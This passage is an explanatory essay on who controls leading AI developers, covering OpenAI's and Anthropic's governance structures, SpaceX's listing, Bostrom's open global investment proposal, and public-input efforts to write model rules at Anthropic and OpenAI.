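The elected attorneys general of Delaware and California are the only link between OpenAI's mission and voters. Either could go to court if the Foundation neglected its purpose. About 40 million people live in the two states, and people elsewhere have no comparable official to turn to. Even in those states, how a charity supervises an AI company is unlikely to decide an election for attorney general.

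### Musk's suit

Musk also tried to enforce the mission in court. He had helped found OpenAI and given it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued, arguing that Altman and others had turned a charity into a vehicle for private gain. He asked the court, among other things, to remove Altman. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had waited too long to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal.

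Because the case turned on timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to the public. Few people can bring such a claim, because the law generally leaves the enforcement of a charity's purposes to the attorney general and lets donors sue only in limited circumstances. A donor also needs enough money for years of litigation. Musk had the money, but he also owned a competing AI company, xAI, which gave him his own reasons to want to hold OpenAI back.

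### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic has never been controlled by a charity. It split the powers that normally come with a share among five classes of stock, which its S-1 filing describes as follows.

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, also the founders | General matters, 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
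| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustee seats, and trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five in 2023. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees have since appointed one another by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed one empty seat and four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke,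 the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. Since the board appoints the chief executive, the trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei, much as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. The trust's influence on other decisions is less direct. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions, though it seems able to do so only through its directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They do get advance notice of certain steps, such as handing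 a sufficiently capable model to someone else, early enough for the trust's directors to object.

The trust has the right to fill a majority of the board seats, but it can lose its majority of the votes when one of those seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in early October 2026 that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a resignation in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by naming a fourth director. It had been slow to fill vacancies before. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained in 2024 that the trust had not replaced either of two departed trustees and had left another board seat empty.

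### Why 50.1% decides alone

General matters include the election of the three remaining directors, shareholder proposals, and shareholder votes on mergers or changes to the charter. The founders' single share carries 50.1% of the vote on these matters, so it decides any that require only a simple majority.

A holder's share of the votes can therefore be a poor guide to its voting power, meaning how often its vote changes the outcome. If three shareholders hold 40%, 35% and 25% of a company, any two of them make a majority and none can win alone, so all three have equal voting power. If the largest holding rises to 50.1%, that shareholder can decide every majority vote alone, and the other two have no voting power even though they own 49.9% of the company between them.

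In its filing, Anthropic warns holders of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote". Buying more Class A shares doesn't help, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many Anthropic issues.

The founders' company decides by majority how to cast the vote, so any four of the seven founders control it, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the other six voted by tossing coins, they would split three to three in 20 of 64 cases, so the seventh would decide the result about 31% of the time. When the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share follows the split among the Class A votes, which gives public shareholders influence over how it is voted. Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, but they could if one abstained or left.

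The founders' voting control depends very little on how much of Anthropic they own. Each had about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together owned roughly a tenth of it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave the seven with around 2% of the company and still 50.1% of the vote.

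The founders and the trust limit each other. A sale of Anthropic would normally need approval from the board, where the trust's directors have the majority, and then from the shareholders, where the founders do. Either group could refuse, so power is divided between the four sitting trustees and the seven founders.

### What ends the founders' control

The Class F share has no expiry date, and shareholders cannot vote to end it. It lapses once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. The founders could plausibly stay for decades.

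After that, Class A shareholders would decide general matters, but they still could not take over the company quickly. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, so shareholders could replace only some of the directors in any one year. The trust would keep its majority because the Class T share has no expiry date.

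### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's position depends on how hard it is to change the trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who had helped to design the trust, describes three ways to change it. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

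Anthropic defended the last route as a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong, and said the majority required would rise as the trust's power grew. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* replied that the company had never publicly demonstrated that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Outsiders could not settle the argument because the trust agreement was not public. It was still unpublished in early October 2026, when loops searched the company's charter, found no way for shareholders to override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism had to be in the agreement.

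Anthropic later introduced a founders' share. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve it before the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If this is right, the failsafe has passed from outside investors to the people whom the trust is meant to supervise.

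It would also give Anthropic's founders and staff a formal way to resist the trust's directors. At OpenAI in November 2023, the chief executive and loyal staff defeated the board by threatening to walk out. Anthropic's founders and staff could instead vote to change the trust if they objected to what its directors had done. This has some appeal, since the employees know the company and 700 people are harder to capture than five. But the employees work for the founders, and most of them have a large financial stake in the company's success.

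Outsiders have no comparable way to make the trust do its job. It is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue an aim and has no named beneficiaries who could complain to a court. The 2024 LessWrong post quotes a statement that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Because Anthropic was never a charity, it has no equivalent of the two elected attorneys general who watch OpenAI's Foundation.

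### Investors restrained, and the public absent

Both structures restrain investors. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, by Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, but their shares carried no general vote. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI but can't appoint any of its directors.

Investors who are also suppliers have other kinds of influence. Anthropic had promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months. Google sells it computing power and finances it, and the contracts set when Anthropic may draw the money and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either, but its job offers in November 2023 made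 the staff's threat to leave credible.

The public elects nobody at either company. OpenAI's Foundation directors choose their successors, Anthropic's trustees choose theirs, and the founders have their role because they started the company. Anyone with $83 could buy a Class A share in the offering, but a million new shareholders would have had no more say than one. Proposals to share control through wide public shareholding face the same difficulty unless the shares carry votes that can decide something. Anthropic has also put the 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a fund for public benefit, but these shares carry no general vote.

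The companies reply that the insulation from investors is deliberate. Anthropic argued in 2023 that customers and suppliers can bargain with a developer over price and terms, but the general public has no contract and can't charge for the risks it bears. Ordinary corporate governance would therefore serve the public worst where the side effects are largest. Directors who don't fear an investor revolt can hold back a dangerous model even while a rival releases its own. According to the filing, the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

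This arrangement has respectable precedents. The family that controls the *New York Times* holds shares that elect most of the company's directors, and the paper can print stories that drive away advertisers. Investors can be short-sighted, and a referendum on each model release would be a poor way to judge technical risk.

The reply explains why investors should have less power, but not why these particular people should have it instead, or who corrects them when they are wrong. Protection from investors lets a careful founder delay a model, but it would also protect a reckless founder who released it. Readers who lose faith in a newspaper can buy another, but people who never used Claude could still be harmed by an attack that it helped someone carry out. OpenAI has said that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone, but nobody outside the company has so far gained a vote on its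 board as a result.

The overseers' expertise also matters. Anthropic's first trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, who left the following year. The four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October 2026 are eminent in health, security, economics and physics, but none made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a sound body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The trustees can take advice, but they choose the directors who would have to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, and those directors would depend largely on what Anthropic's staff told them.

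### Three researchers lose their jobs

OpenAI's directors also depend on the staff, so a dispute there in October 2026 bears on who controls the company. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gave both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

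The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Korbak answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

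Both accounts may be partly true. A developer has good reasons to keep some information secret, including from evaluators, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful work. The public evidence doesn't settle whether these three did. OpenAI wrote the policy, ran the investigation and imposed the penalty, and no outside body has published its own findings.

The company's history also makes its staff wary. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

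The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but both it and an attorney general must learn of a reason to act. Some of that information will come from outside evaluators, who need employees to speak frankly about what a model did in testing. In 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees could reverse a board decision because the company could not do without them. Three employees would not have that leverage, so they need legal protection. A California law in force since January 2026 protects safety staff at large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate it. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

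## Shares for the world: Bostrom's open global investment proposal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for the book *Superintelligence*, thinks ordinary shares could still be a major way to share control of advanced AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under existing corporate law. People, funds and governments everywhere could buy shares, and a host government would regulate and tax the companies. Bostrom considers this close to the present situation and intends it for the years before superintelligence. He offers it as an option to compare with others and is not very confident that it is the best one.

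When Bostrom wrote the paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were all private. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to list, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and now the owner of the AI model Grok, was days from its own listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). SpaceX has since partly tested the proposal.

### The American example, clause by clause

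Bostrom's fullest example has twelve clauses and a single developer, AGI Corp. It is a listed American company, either an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation (clause a). Individuals, sovereign wealth funds and other investors around the world buy its shares, and any initial offering spreads them widely (b). All shares entitle their holders to profits, but a Class A share might carry 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000 (c). Anyone could buy Class A shares. Classes B and C might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares for founders and other key parties. Foreign states and their citizens, including those of rival powers, may buy shares, up to perhaps 20% for any one country (d).

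Friendly governments could then help AGI Corp win by subsidizing it and limiting its competitors' access to chips (e). AGI Corp could also buy those competitors, with the American government waiving antitrust law (f). Bostrom drops both clauses in a version with several developers, and he doesn't choose between the versions. The choice matters because clauses (e) and (f) would remove the rival companies whose AI might otherwise protect people from AGI Corp's.

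The charter would set stricter requirements for the board than usual, such as more frequent meetings and resources for internal oversight (g). Ideally, charities whose purpose is to benefit all humanity would own a significant portion of the shares (h).

AGI Corp would have to obey American law, so the government could ban an unsafe product, halt development until the company met safety standards, or vet technical staff to prevent spying (i). But the company would use every available legal means to make expropriation slow and costly (j). Political leaders would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits (k). The company would also place many of its data centres abroad, out of any one government's reach (l).

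The government's power to regulate under clause (i) could undermine the promises in (j) and (k). A two-year ban on the company's best model could cost shareholders as much as a heavy tax, and they would find it hard to prove that safety was only a pretext.

### What a share gives its owner

A share gives its owner a claim on profits, through dividends or a higher share price. It usually also gives a vote on directors, mergers and changes to the charter, but not on whether to release a model or what rules the model should follow.

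A listed company also has to publish its accounts and main risks, which its owners and anyone else can read. Bostrom counts disclosure among the reasons developers stay private, since it can help competitors. He mentions listing in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands as a way to minimize disclosure. Such a listing might make shares easier to sell worldwide, but the buyers would know less about what they owned.

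Finally, a share can give its owner legal standing, the right to bring a case. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, for example over gross mismanagement, and any damages go to the company. SpaceX requires a 3% stake to bring such a suit, which Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* valued at roughly $37 billion. Fortune (2026) concluded that probably only Musk owned enough to sue. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026), the company's bylaws send most other shareholder disputes to a Texas business court, with arbitration as a fallback, and rule out class actions and juries.

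### A tenth of the profits and a hundredth of the votes

Suppose AGI Corp has a billion shares, divided among Bostrom's three classes as follows.

| Class | Votes per share | Shares | Portion of profits | Votes | Portion of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 770 million | 77% | 770 million | 7.7% |
| B | 10 | 223 million | 22.3% | 2,230 million | 22.3% |
| C | 1,000 | 7 million | 0.7% | 7,000 million | 70% |
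| Total | | 1,000 million | 100% | 10,000 million | 100% |

If people in one country own 100 million of AGI Corp's 1 billion shares, all of them Class A, they receive 10% of the profits, or $5 billion in a year when the company pays out $50 billion. But they have only 100 million of the 10 billion votes, or 1%.

Even 1% exaggerates their influence, because the Class C holders win every simple-majority vote if they agree. Swapping the country's shares for Class B would raise its portion of the votes to 9.2% (1,000 million of 10,900 million), but the Class C holders would still win with 64%. Requiring 75% of the votes for mergers would help more. With the original shares, the Class C holders would then need another 5%, and the country's 1% might occasionally decide the outcome.

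Splits like this are common. According to Lichtenberg, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control* put Musk's holding at 42.5% of the equity and 83.8% of the votes. SpaceX also sought small investors while leaving Musk in control. Choe (2026), in *SpaceX wants regular investors to help its stock launch*, reported that up to 30% of the offering could go to them, against the usual 5% to 10%.

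Investors don't seem much bothered by limited voting rights. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that, since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Buyers who mainly want income therefore have little reason to insist on votes.

### Why Bostrom thinks it could work

Open global investment would use companies, stock exchanges and property law that already exist, while a new international body would need years of negotiation. AI companies and their investors would resist it less than nationalisation, and private buyers could provide the money. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, estimates that the proposal would take months to set up, compared with years for a project run by one or more governments.

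Bostrom also argues that property law may bind the United States more firmly than international agreements do. In a later version of the paper, he recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue their atomic cooperation after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. The American constitution requires just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. This is an advantage, but it protects the value of a share better than the voting rights. The government could meet its constitutional duty by buying out every foreign investor at a fair price, which would leave them with no say in the company.

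Bostrom argues from incentives that influential people who own shares will defend the company's independence, and that rival states will have less to fear from each other's success. In an interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he gave the example of Chinese investors buying into American AI companies and Americans into Chinese ones. Suppose the winner of a race earns 100 and the loser nothing. If each country owns 20% of the other's company, the winning country keeps 80 and the losing one gets 20. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from 100 to 60, so each country has less reason to take risks to be first.

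Owning shares in an AI company would entitle foreign investors to part of its profits, but not to the military power its AI might provide. Bostrom accepts that shareholding on today's scale would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own AI projects, though he thinks it might make those projects a little less urgent.

The same incentives could also make AGI Corp harder to restrain. Shareholders would lose money from a safety halt, as they would from expropriation, so ministers and business leaders with large holdings would have reason to oppose both. When critics objected that the model doesn't build towards a pause in AI development, Bostrom replied, in Algon's summary, that a pause would suit a different kind of proposal.

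### More inclusive than a national project?

Bostrom compares open investment with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they all had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that world share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, a slightly lower but still very high level of inequality.

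This favours open investment as a way to share profits, and taxes on those profits would spread them further. But open investment can distribute votes more unequally than the national project would. In the invented company, a few holders of Class C shares have 70% of the votes. If the other 30% are distributed as unequally as shares are worldwide, with a coefficient of 0.91, the coefficient for all votes is 1 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.97. Under the same assumption about the remaining votes, the company's distribution is more unequal than the national project's once a few insiders hold more than about 53% of the votes.

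The national project might not give citizens equal influence either. Bostrom points out that only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. He also argues that open investment creates two centres of power, since either the company or the government can stop a dangerous step. This improves on a project in which the government alone decides, as long as the two don't join forces. nonplus estimates that an alliance between a head of government and a leading developer is one of the most likely routes to extreme power.

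Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favors a project run by a coalition of democratic governments, but raises the concern that such a project could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

### Who ends up with the shares

Richer people can get more votes in a company even when every share carries one vote, because they can buy more shares. Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence per person, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of these people and let them decide democratically how to vote. This could help if the institution really consults them, but a government that ignores its citizens on other matters is unlikely to ask them how to vote its shares.

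Early buyers have an even larger advantage. Investing $1,000 in a developer worth $1 billion buys a stake a thousand times as large as investing $1,000 once it is worth $1 trillion, ignoring dilution from later share issues. The cryptographer Wei Dai objected that the plan would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom replied, according to Algon, that nobody now taxes people for raising that risk and that it might be wrong to punish them afterwards for following the existing rules. He would accept higher taxes on the largest gains, but not rates close to 100%. His answer addresses fairness to investors more than the incentive the plan creates for people founding AI companies today, who can foresee the reward.

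Small shareholders seldom act together. If two million people own the invented country's 100 million shares, each has 50 votes out of 10 billion and almost no reason to study the company's proposals. None of them could sue under a rule like SpaceX's, but a single national fund holding all 100 million shares could, because it would own 10% of the stock.

Large funds don't always succeed, either. *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (Truth on the Market, 2026) recounts that the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the California pension fund CalPERS wrote to SpaceX in May 2026, calling its terms "novel and extreme". After the listing, there was still a voting block of 85.1% with no end date, according to National Law Review (2026). The funds could decline to buy, but too many other investors wanted the shares for their refusal to force a change.

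### What the host government can still do

The host government could override all these shareholders. American officials can already review foreign investments for security risks and limit a foreign investor's votes and access to information, which might leave a foreign shareholder with its income but much less influence. The government could also forbid AGI Corp from selling its best systems abroad, and Bostrom expects that the government may want to do so.

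Critics doubt that the United States can make credible promises to foreign investors, and note that China limits foreign investment. Bostrom answers that such doubts make his model less likely but not less desirable, and that strong demand for American financial assets shows continuing trust. But buyers of government bonds trust the government only to pay its debts, which is a much smaller promise than leaving a company alone when that company could decide a war.

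His most forceful remedy would give other states a veto that doesn't depend on owning shares. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to AGI Corp's data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut the data centres down. The United States would have to permit this on its own soil and leave it in place during a crisis, which would be hard for any government.

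### A say without buying shares

Workers, users and communities could also gain a role without paying for it. *Shared Code*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology, describes several ways to do this.

| Arrangement | Who gets a role | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board seats for workers | Employees | Large German companies | Staff may not share the public's interests |
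| Employee shares with extra votes | Employees | Ginkgo Bioworks, with ten votes a share | Staff gain financially from risky growth |
| Stakeholder council | A changing group of experts and citizens | Meta's Oversight Board, though its members are appointed experts | The company may decide whether to obey |
| Perpetual purpose trust | Trustees with a fixed mission | Patagonia, the clothing company | Investors may be reluctant, especially with a young company |
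| Golden share | An outside body guarding the mission | Rolls-Royce, where the British government holds one | It can block only specified actions |
| Member ownership | Organisations that use the service | The Associated Press, and Visa in its early years | Members can later sell to investors, as Visa's did |

In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers fill half the seats on the supervisory board, but the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, breaks ties. Workers get the same papers as the other members and can argue before a decision, but they can't outvote the shareholders' side if it stays united. A stakeholder council with one seat on an AI company's board would be in a similar but weaker position. The Collective Intelligence Project also suggests that juries of specialists judge how serious a worrying test result is, which would involve outsiders in decisions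 about releasing models.

Member ownership would give a vote to people who depend on the product. If the rural clinics in the earlier example had belonged to a cooperative that owned the developer, they could have voted on the rule about drug doses. People harmed by a model they never used would still have no vote, unless the cooperative reserved places for them.

The usual objection to letting a cooperative or a citizens' council control an AI developer is that investors want control in return for the billions that training a model costs. The SpaceX listing weakens this objection, since investors paid for shares that gave them almost no control. An AI developer could sell the same kind of share and give the controlling votes to a cooperative or a citizens' council instead of the founders. Bostrom's Class C shares would work just as well if either body held them, but the founders would have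 to give them up, or a legislature would have to force them to.

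## Asking the public to write a model's rules: Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025

A citizens' council that controlled an AI developer would still have to find out what people wanted and turn it into instructions a model could follow. Anthropic tried one way of doing this in 2023, and OpenAI tried another in 2025. Each company asked about a thousand people how its models should behave, then decided for itself what to do with the answers.

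Anthropic's attempt built on Constitutional AI, its method for training a model on written principles. The principles are plain sentences such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." During training, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a second AI model picks the one that better fits a given principle. After many comparisons, the first model tends to write the kind of answer that gets picked. Retraining the model on rewritten principles therefore changes how it behaves.

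An older method relies on paid workers who compare answers, and outsiders can't easily tell what values their choices add up to. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a written list of principles is much easier for the public to read and debate. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reasoned that if a model could learn from such a list, the public could write it.

### A thousand Americans and 1,127 statements

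CIP and Anthropic recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but could not be balanced by race because the company's tools did not track it.

They also admitted only people who already knew something about AI. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account from October 2023, participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In trials without this filter, people submitted confused and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product have never discussed it, so the participants probably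 resembled Americans who followed AI news more than Americans in general.

The participants used Polis, a free online tool for finding out what large groups think. They could agree with a statement, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 starting examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

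CIP removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Some removals were judgement calls. CIP discarded one statement that would have kept AI away from people with criminal records, because it was about who could use the chatbot and the organisers wanted principles for how it should answer.

### A score that rewards agreement between groups

The organisers could have kept the statements with the most support overall. They worried that a large group would then outvote a smaller one on everything, so they used a score that rewards agreement across groups. Polis compares everyone's votes and puts people who voted alike into the same group. For each group, it estimates how likely a member is to agree with a statement:

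(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' results together. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from looking like certainty. If one person has voted and agreed, for example, the formula gives 2/3 instead of 1.

Suppose there are two groups, and 100 people in one and 50 in the other vote on two statements.

| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Score | Total agreements |
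| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 95 of 100 agree: 96/102 = 0.94 | 20 of 50 agree: 21/52 = 0.40 | 0.38 | 115 |
| Y | 70 of 100 agree: 71/102 = 0.70 | 36 of 50 agree: 37/52 = 0.71 | 0.50 | 106 |

Statement X has more supporters, but Y wins because most people in both groups agree with it.

Polis also found two groups among Anthropic's participants, one nearly twice as large as the other. To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. Even if everyone in the larger group agreed, just under 28% of the smaller group, or about a tenth of all participants, could keep a statement out by disagreeing or passing.

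*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. This understates the protection the smaller group had, but the score protects only minorities whose votes are distinctive and numerous enough to form their own group. If the members of a small religion were split between the two groups, their objections would barely change the result.

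The score also tends to remove the questions on which people most need a decision. Under one proposed statement, AI would put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and under another it would put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The groups did not agree on either, so both statements dropped out. A model still has to answer questions in which the common good and individual liberty conflict, and the public's constitution doesn't specify which should come first.

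### The public's constitution and Anthropic's

The finished document had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints both lists and estimates that they share about half their concepts and values. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Its principles were also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

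Some of the public's principles are too vague to guide anyone, such as choosing the response "that has the most good qualities". Others can conflict, such as avoiding encouragement of unlawful acts and going along with the user's questions "without filter". The researchers had selected each principle separately, so nobody had voted on which should take priority. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model and that resolving them will take much more human input.

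The lists also differ on medical advice. Anthropic's constitution included a principle favoring answers that gave none, although the model could discuss general questions about medicine. The public's list has no such principle, and a proposal that AI should not give advice at all got too little support to be included. Nurses in the rural clinics imagined earlier, who lost the model's help with drug doses, would probably have preferred the public's list. Still, the lack of a principle is only weak evidence of what the participants wanted.

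### A model trained on the public's rules

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. On a broad test of knowledge, the model with the public's constitution got 72.3% of the answers right and the one with Anthropic's got 72.4%. On school mathematics, they got 85.6% and 85.2%. People who compared the two in conversation found them about equally helpful.

They rated the company's version slightly more harmless, by 22 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic had reported no significant difference.

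The clearest improvement was in bias. One test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information for a definite answer. The public's model did so less often in all nine categories, and the improvement was especially large for disability.

Another test compared the models' opinions with those of Americans in surveys. The public's model resembled every political group slightly less than the company's version did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot to be neutral even on questions where they take a side. If so, a developer could not infer the rules people want from their political views alone.

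When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. They also trained both models with the same requests. Anthropic later said this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those requests.

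Seemingly technical decisions also mattered. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for having been inappropriate and harmful. Anthropic fixed this by giving less weight in training to examples of harmless behaviour. Participants did not vote on that adjustment, though it may have changed the models more than many of the 75 principles did.

There is no sign that the public's constitution as a whole ever governed a product. When Anthropic published the results, Claude was running on the constitution that Anthropic's employees had written. For Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic did add a principle from the exercise about respecting disability rights. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote after consulting outside experts.

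### OpenAI compares the public with its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its models' rules in the Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024. In February 2025 OpenAI said that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had already led to some changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a larger effort. Its roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third of the participants in the United States. All had to read English, which excluded most of the world's population, though they could explain their choices in their own languages.

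OpenAI showed each participant between five and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their rankings. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec or write principles. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so OpenAI could see where the public's preferences differed from its rules.

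On average, people agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. People disagreed with the AI mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how the AI model interpreted the rules, which are often ambiguous. OpenAI had also trained this model on data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'.

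OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the responses and suggested amendments. In the other, an AI model looked for patterns, wrote amendments and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the public's. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

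OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of one adopted change. The Model Spec already allowed persuasive political content, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text clarified that this permission covers content for a broad audience, regardless of which politician, party or campaign it concerns.

OpenAI did not adopt two larger proposals. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI declined because this risked targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it intended to allow this eventually, but postponed the change until it had better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), which reports the same decisions, notes that the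 company kept final authority.

OpenAI had reasonable grounds for caution, because participants judged one answer at a time. Someone who likes a tailored political message may not have considered the effect of a campaign sending ten million of them. Even so, in the changes that OwnYourAI and LLMBase report, OpenAI clarified its wording in response to public views that fitted its existing policy but did not adopt views that conflicted with it.

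### The follow-up in January 2026

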